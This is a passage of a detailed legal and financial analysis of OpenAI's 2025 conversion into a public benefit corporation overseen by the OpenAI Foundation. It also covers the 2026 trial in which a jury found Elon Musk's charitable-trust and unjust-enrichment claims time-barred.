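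In a second letter that May, Not For Private Gain objected that the new corporation's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless its certificate of incorporation gave them one, and that a controlling shareholder has less power over a company than its managers do.

### The terms of October 2025

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26 percent of the new corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. That stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft received 27 percent, leaving 47 percent for employees and other investors.

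The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI called the extra equity "significant" but did not disclose the number of shares, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

Jennings issued a statement of no objection on the day of the closing. Bonta's office had signed an agreement with OpenAI a day earlier, published as California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Their main conditions are nearly the same:

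- The Foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.
- The corporation has the same mission as the Foundation. On safety and security, its directors may consider only that mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and stop the release of a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the corporation's board.
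- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, must serve only on the Foundation's board.
- The corporation must give the Foundation access to its research, models and staff.

Both states also secured continuing oversight. OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' written notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission or a cut in the Foundation's special voting rights. The attorneys general can hire experts to review such a deal at the Foundation's expense. Senior staff must be available to meet their offices every quarter, and the corporation must report publicly on its mission at least once a year. A state court in San Francisco would hear any dispute over California's agreement.

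The notice requirement gives the attorneys general time to sue but no veto. The Foundation's control depends on a special class of shares, Class N, which its board may give up. An attorney general who objected would have three weeks to persuade a judge to intervene.

### Whether the charity got a fair price

The Foundation gave up a claim that is hard to value. Before the restructuring, it reportedly owned about 2 percent of the for-profit arm and was due everything left after investors reached the caps on their returns. Under the new terms, it owns about a quarter of the company and shares in its value from the first dollar, and investors' returns are no longer capped.

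The table shows roughly how different the two claims are. It assumes that the nonprofit received 2 percent of payouts below the total cap and all payouts above it. The cap was above $250 billion and rising, so the table uses two totals, $250 billion and about $560 billion. The higher total assumes ten annual increases in the limit on Microsoft's 2023 investment, which would raise that limit from $60 billion to about $370 billion.

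| Total eventually paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share, old terms, $250 billion cap | Nonprofit's share, old terms, $560 billion cap | Foundation's share, 26 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $255 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $755 billion | $451 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.76 trillion | $4.45 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus the warrant |

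The Foundation would receive more under the old terms once the total passes about $330 billion with the lower cap, or $740 billion with the higher one. The new terms are much better for the Foundation if OpenAI is only moderately successful, and they give it shares it may be able to sell long before investors would have reached their caps.

The best argument for the exchange is that the old structure was holding the company back. OpenAI's lawyers said that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of it, and that those who did invest had insisted on changes. A smaller share of a larger company can be worth more, but the company would have to be much larger. If the old structure would have led to payouts of $1 trillion, the new company would have to pay out between $1.7 trillion and $2.9 trillion for the nonprofit's 26 percent share to match what it would have received.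 New investors under the old structure might also have had caps of their own, which would have put more payouts ahead of the nonprofit's and made its old claim worth less than the table indicates.

The warrant is unlikely to close the gap at very high valuations. A tenfold rise in the share price over 15 years requires growth of about 17 percent a year and, with no new shares, would make the company worth $5 trillion. To match the old terms at that valuation, the warrant would have to bring the Foundation more than $3 trillion, or over 60 percent of the company. In 2019 OpenAI said it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and employees, and if it was right, the charity gave up most of its eventual wealth.

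The restructuring compares more favorably with Musk's bid. When he made it, investors were discussing a valuation of about $300 billion for OpenAI, so he was offering roughly a third of the company's value for both the nonprofit's financial rights and its control. The Foundation ended up with 26 percent and kept part of its control, which is not obviously worse than what Musk offered.

Jennings's office had made fair treatment of the nonprofit one of its three aims, and it hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal, but the office's announcement gave no valuation. In his agreement, Bonta relied on information from OpenAI and on its representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. His promise not to object holds only if OpenAI left out no important facts. The public therefore cannot check how the two regulators decided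 to accept the price.

Critics thought the price was too low. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer group Public Citizen had urged both attorneys general to reject an earlier proposal for a $100 billion stake. After the closing, Not For Private Gain argued that the public lost from the exchange unless the stake and warrant together matched the expected value of the old claim, which it thought unlikely. It also worried that the warrant rewards fast growth even though the Foundation's safety committee may have to slow the company down.

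New share issues can reduce the Foundation's 26 percent stake, because California's agreement does not mention the percentage or protect it against dilution. The Fletcher School puts the holding at about one-fourth of the stock. At that size, each $100 billion increase in the company's value adds about $25 billion to the value of the Foundation's stake.

### How much control the Foundation kept

The Foundation's power to appoint directors is weaker than it looks. All but one of its own directors also sat on the corporation's board at the closing, so in practice they would be supervising themselves. The attorneys general require these directors to take annual training on their separate duties, but under California's agreement the corporation's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide it.

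Chan Loui and Horwitz had proposed a stricter test of independence in February 2025. If the nonprofit gave up control, they wrote, most of its directors should have no financial interest in OpenAI or its partners. They also wanted the nonprofit to receive full payment for the lost control and to have a continuing role in monitoring AI companies. The final deal preserved the mission and considerable nonprofit control, which addressed much of their case against the first plan, but it did not separate the two boards.

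Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. As long as the Foundation holds 26 percent, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote to remove a director it wants to keep. This protects the Foundation well, but the protection would weaken if its stake shrank.

In the restructuring, the nonprofit gave up its right to govern AGI, along with the old structure's provision that Microsoft had no rights to that technology. Directors must consider only the mission on safety and security matters, but on other matters, such as lobbying or prices, they may weigh it against shareholders' profits.

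The events of November 2023 give reason to doubt that formal control is enough. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman because it had lost confidence in his honesty, but Microsoft and most of the staff objected. He soon returned, and directors who had opposed him left. The petitioners saw this as proof that the board could not protect the charity's assets. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the employees' support was sincere and that OpenAI had since added independent directors and stronger conflict-of-interest rules. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen sided with the petitioners. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business.

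Weissman went too far, since the board did try in 2023. The new agreements also give the board a written duty it lacked then, to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. If the Foundation's directors approve a dangerous model for commercial reasons, the attorneys general can now cite that duty. The safeguard still depends on officials learning of the decision in time and being willing to sue.

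### After the closing

Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The California agreement binds only OpenAI and the attorney general and does not purport to end Musk's case. Both parties reserved their rights in other litigation and over other transactions. Bonta agreed not to object to the 2025 restructuring but did not give up any claim over the 2019 transfer. Jennings also left open the option of going to court if OpenAI failed to serve the public.

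In April 2026, weeks before Musk's trial, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, urged the two attorneys general to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in Musk's efforts to block the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Kwon accused Musk of trying to take control of the nonprofit for personal gain.

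## The 2026 trial: breach, time limits and remedies

On 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection, Judge Gonzalez Rogers let Musk drop his fraud claims. Fortune (2026) reported that, of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint, only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained for trial against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Microsoft faced a claim that it had aided and abetted the breach of trust. Musk no longer had to prove that anyone had lied to him, but he still had to show that his gifts created a trust and that OpenAI breached it, and to overcome OpenAI's defence that he had sued too late.

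### An advisory jury and eight questions

Parties in federal court generally have a right to a jury when they sue for damages, but judges traditionally decide claims about trusts, though they may ask a jury for advice. Berg (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* that Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on 16 April to use an advisory jury and split the trial. The jury would advise on liability, and Gonzalez Rogers alone would decide on remedies.

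Jurors heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses and received 17 pages of legal instructions, according to Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans*. Gonzalez Rogers told them that a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease creates a trust, while a gift to the hospital generally does not. In January she had used the broader example of a gift for medical research. The narrower example was worse for Musk because requiring OpenAI to stay nonprofit and open-source is not much like restricting a gift to research on one disease.

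Musk's lawyers did have a 2015 message from before he made any payments. Altman had asked him for $30 million over five years, and Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want his money to support a project that later went in "the wrong direction". The message avoids the timing problem of his 2017 ultimatum, but he did not say which direction would be wrong.

The verdict form had eight questions. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) noted that the first questions, on time limits, could "short-circuit" the rest.

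### Musk's case for breach

Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI's for-profit arm to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The Picassos stood for the software and staff that the nonprofit had transferred in 2019. According to Musk, the for-profit arm then sold rights in the technology to Microsoft and closed it to everyone else.

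Molo also argued that insiders had grown rich. By the trial, Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion and Sutskever's about $7 billion. Altman had holdings worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as Helion Energy and the chipmaker Cerebras, which had made multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). A charity may pay competitive salaries, so large rewards alone do not prove a breach. But a $30 billion stake is far more than a competitive salary, and Musk said he had given his money on condition that it enrich nobody.

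Molo's most damaging documents were Brockman's private notes from 2017, which OpenAI had to hand over during the lawsuit. The January ruling published by FindLaw quotes them at length. In September, while the founders were fighting over control, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" After Musk's ultimatum that month, Brockman and Altman assured him that they wanted to keep the nonprofit. But in November Brockman wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" and "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a for-profit company with a social mission). He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him", meaning Musk, and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it without him. Days later he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

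These notes would have helped Musk most with the fraud claims he dropped, because they suggest that Brockman did not mean what he told Musk. For the trust claim, which doesn't require a lie, the notes show that Brockman knew Musk expected a nonprofit, but he wrote them after OpenAI had received Musk's largest gifts. They also partly support OpenAI's version of events. Brockman was uneasy about converting the nonprofit "without him", which suggests that the founders were quarrelling over who would own a future company.

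### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI said it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). One of Brockman's assurances fits that defence. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI would "try" its best to remain a nonprofit, which did not guarantee that it would remain one.

Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI. They said that when they refused, he stopped funding it, tried to merge it into Tesla and eventually abandoned it. OpenAI added that he sued only after it had succeeded and he had started a competitor, xAI. It also raised "unclean hands", a defence that bars a plaintiff who has himself behaved badly in the matter, because Musk had tried to hire away its employees for a rival AI business.

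Outside the jury's presence, Gonzalez Rogers called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk warned of the dangers of a for-profit OpenAI while building his own for-profit AI company, xAI. She repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about AI safety, even though Musk counted safe development among the purposes of his gifts.

OpenAI's lawyers also pointed to the nonprofit's stake in the business, by then worth about $200 billion, and called the nonprofit one of the best-funded charities in the world. That is a strong reply to the charge that somebody stripped the charity of its assets, but a much weaker one to the claim that OpenAI broke the terms of a gift. For example, a museum that accepts paintings on condition that the public can see them breaks that condition if it sells them, even at an excellent price.

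OpenAI also argued that it had spent Musk's donations years before he sued. If the trust covered only his cash, little was left to misuse by 2023. Musk needed the trust to cover the technology his money had helped pay for, which was harder to prove because many other people's money and work had gone into it.

### What Microsoft knew

To hold Microsoft liable, Musk had to show that it actually knew of the specific breach and gave substantial help. A vague suspicion was not enough, though a jury may infer knowledge from the circumstances.

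His earliest evidence was a March 2018 email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, written after Altman had told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Scott wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine, "ideologically", that they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Notes of an October 2020 meeting record someone saying "we are effectively owning" what was presumably OpenAI, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, saying that the company needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". In 2022 Altman shared with Microsoft a restructuring plan partly intended to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

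Microsoft answered that it had checked OpenAI carefully and found no special conditions on Musk's gifts. OpenAI had promised in its investment agreements that the deals broke no obligation to anyone else, and it had disclosed no agreement with Musk in its 2016 application for tax exemption. Microsoft also first invested after OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm.

Gonzalez Rogers found in January that Musk's evidence was enough for a trial. The evidence shows that Microsoft executives expected donors to be unhappy, but not that they knew of a legal duty to Musk, and Scott's word "ideologically" suggests he was not thinking of one. The notes from the October 2020 meeting also created a problem for Musk, who had complained publicly about Microsoft's hold on OpenAI a month earlier. The more clearly Microsoft understood his objection then, the harder it was for him to say that he discovered the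 grounds for it years later.

### When the clock started

A statute of limitations usually runs from the moment a claim is complete. California's discovery rule delays the start until the plaintiff knows, or should know, that he has a claim. Jurors had to apply a three-year limit to the trust claim and a two-year limit to the unjust enrichment claim. Musk sued on 5 August 2024, so the trust claim was too late if he knew or should have known of it before 5 August 2021, and the unjust enrichment claim was too late if he knew or should have known of it before 5 August 2022.

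Musk first pleaded breach of charitable trust in November 2024. Courts generally treat a new claim against an existing defendant as filed with the original complaint if it concerns the same events, which would explain the August date. But Microsoft only became a defendant on 14 November 2024, so with a three-year limit its cut-off was 14 November 2021.

The table shows when Musk would have had to sue if the clock had started at each of five events.

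| Event | Date | Last date for the trust claim | Last date for unjust enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk suspects that he is "being swindled" | 2017 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Altman sends him a term sheet for the for-profit arm | 31 August 2018 | 31 August 2021 | 31 August 2020 |
| OpenAI announces the for-profit arm | 11 March 2019 | 11 March 2022 | 11 March 2021 |
| Musk writes that Microsoft has "captured" OpenAI | September 2020 | September 2023 | September 2022 |
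| Microsoft invests $10 billion | January 2023 | January 2026 | January 2025 |

Musk's claims were in time only if the limitation period began with the 2023 deal, but the two earliest events are weak starting points. In 2017 OpenAI had no for-profit arm, and a donor cannot sue over a breach that hasn't happened. The 2018 term sheet described a plan, and it matters mainly because it gave Musk a reason to look closely at what OpenAI did next.

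Musk learned more in March 2019, when Altman sent him a draft announcement of the capped-profit company five days before OpenAI published it. Musk did not reply to the draft, but on the day of the announcement he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm". In July Microsoft announced its first $1 billion investment in OpenAI. People close to Musk also received information about OpenAI's plans.

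In September 2020 Musk responded to news that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Microsoft's lawyer repeatedly returned to this post at trial. It is the most persuasive evidence on timing, because Musk was already making the two central complaints of his lawsuit, that OpenAI had closed its technology and was serving a private company, more than ten months before the cut-off for the trust claim. If the time limit ran from that post, even his first lawsuit, filed in February 2024, would have been too late.

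The first of Musk's two replies was that OpenAI had hidden the extent of the change. The evidence partly supports this. Altman told him in March 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit", but apparently never told him about the asset transfer or how high the profit cap was. In January Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the time limits for fraud and unjust enrichment without a trial, partly because OpenAI's founders had repeatedly reassured Musk.

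Musk also argued that the breach happened gradually and was complete only in 2023. He testified that Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 investments had not troubled him, but that with the third, in 2023, OpenAI "stole the charity". Molo called the 2023 deal, which was much larger, a "horse of a different color". Daily Journal reported Musk's argument that the deal removed the profit caps. Microsoft's return on it was still limited, though the limit was set to rise each year from 2025.

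Musk's best evidence of a breach dated from 2019, when the nonprofit transferred its technology and staff. To sue in time, he had to treat the events of that year as harmless or hidden and base his claim mainly on those of 2023. OpenAI's position was awkward too, because its lawyers had to argue that Musk should have recognised a claim years earlier while insisting that he never had one.

### The verdict

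On Monday 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims against OpenAI, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, too late. According to Exlitem, a legal website, those findings ended the jury's work under the verdict form's instructions. Daily Journal reported that the jury also found the claim against Microsoft too late, but Law360 reported that the jurors never had to consider that claim, which was for aiding and abetting.

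Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed all three claims from the bench. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, "which is why I was prepared to dismiss it on the spot", and that a brief written ruling would follow. Neither she nor the jury decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether anyone had breached it or whether Musk had unclean hands.

### Who would have received the money

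Gonzalez Rogers was already hearing evidence on remedies when the verdict came, an hour into the testimony of Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan. Wazzan attributed up to $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions, about 3,500 times the $38 million Musk gave. He multiplied the value of the for-profit business by the nonprofit's share, then by the portion of the nonprofit's value he credited to Musk.

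In January Musk had asked for this money for himself. OpenAI (2026) said in a court filing of 10 April that the nonprofit would have paid it. In that case, Musk's suit over damage to the charity would have taken money from the charity itself, and the full $134 billion would have been about two thirds of its $200 billion stake.

On 7 April, less than three weeks before jury selection, Musk changed his request so that all wrongful gains, including Microsoft's, would go to the nonprofit. He also asked the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, remove Altman and Brockman as officers, undo the October 2025 restructuring and keep authority over "[a]ny future product release, capital raise, or corporate transaction". His lawyer Marc Toberoff told the press that Musk was "not seeking a single dollar for himself".

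The new request suited a charitable trust much better, but it made it unclear who would pay the $134 billion. Wazzan had testified before trial that all the gains he calculated belonged to the nonprofit, and that he had not analysed the profits of Altman, Brockman or any other OpenAI defendant. A court could not sensibly order a charity to return its own gains to itself. Musk would have needed new evidence of what each of the other defendants had wrongly received.

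OpenAI objected that Musk was again trying to sue on the nonprofit's behalf, though the judge had ruled in 2025 that he had no standing to do so. It added that under California law only a director, enough of a charity's members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a director. The last-minute change was hard to defend because in March, when the judge asked, Musk's lawyers had said they sought the same remedy on every claim. But Musk had already sought some wider relief in 2024, when he asked the court to cancel contracts that conflicted with the nonprofit's purposes.

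Undoing the restructuring would have been even harder. Musk had not tried to stop the deal when OpenAI disclosed the final form of it in September 2025, and both attorneys general had since accepted it. His own nonprofit expert, David Schizer, testified that his concern was "not this [2025] transaction itself" but earlier ones. That testimony also drew attention back to events outside the time limit.

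### A "calendar technicality"

Musk said the court had ruled "just on a calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, saying the result would set "a precedent to loot charities". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called Gonzalez Rogers an activist who had "used the jury as a fig leaf". The charge is weak because Musk had agreed to the advisory jury, and the same judge had refused in January to dismiss his claims as too late.

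OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "a substantive one" and accused Musk of saving up his claims to use as a weapon against a competitor. The jury found that Musk sued too late but made no finding on why he waited.

Time limits still served a purpose here. In early 2019 a court could have stopped the asset transfer before Microsoft had invested anything. By 2024 Microsoft had invested $13 billion, thousands of people had built careers and savings around the company, and witnesses had to remember conversations from seven or more years earlier. A donor who waits can let others take those risks, then sue for a share only if the venture succeeds.

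Musk's complaint is stronger when a charity changes slowly. Charities may own businesses, so a donor who sues at the first sign of commercial activity will probably lose, but one who waits for clear proof may miss the deadline. Musk's warning about looting goes too far, though, because the finding concerns what one donor knew and when, and it does not bind the attorneys general, who have longer to sue. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes more narrowly that private individuals cannot be relied on to enforce a nonprofit's duties.

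### The appeal and the remaining claims

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, would hear Musk's appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would have difficulty winning because timing was a question of fact, according to Fortune (2026). The jury's verdict has "no standing" on appeal, the law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). Under the federal rules, a judge who uses an advisory jury must make her own findings, and an appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. Musk would struggle to meet that standard because the September 2020 post is in evidence.

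Musk would have a better chance if he argued a legal error, which appeals judges consider afresh. According to Piedmont Exedra, the trust claim failed if Musk knew or should have known at any time before August 2021 that he could sue. He could argue that the 2023 deal was a separate breach with its own three-year time limit, regardless of what he knew about earlier breaches. He would then have to show, without relying on the 2019 transfer, that the 2023 deal breached the trust.

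Gonzalez Rogers had also postponed a second group of claims. In these, Musk's side accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of antitrust violations, unfair competition and false advertising, while OpenAI has counterclaims against Musk for unfair competition and interference with its business prospects. A party can normally appeal only after the trial court has resolved every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them, so the postponed claims could affect when the Ninth Circuit hears the trust case.

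Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought the trial had made the antitrust claims harder to prove because witness after witness described fierce competition in AI. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported that Musk won an order in July that could lead to the court considering those claims, though Gonzalez Rogers had been sceptical of them.
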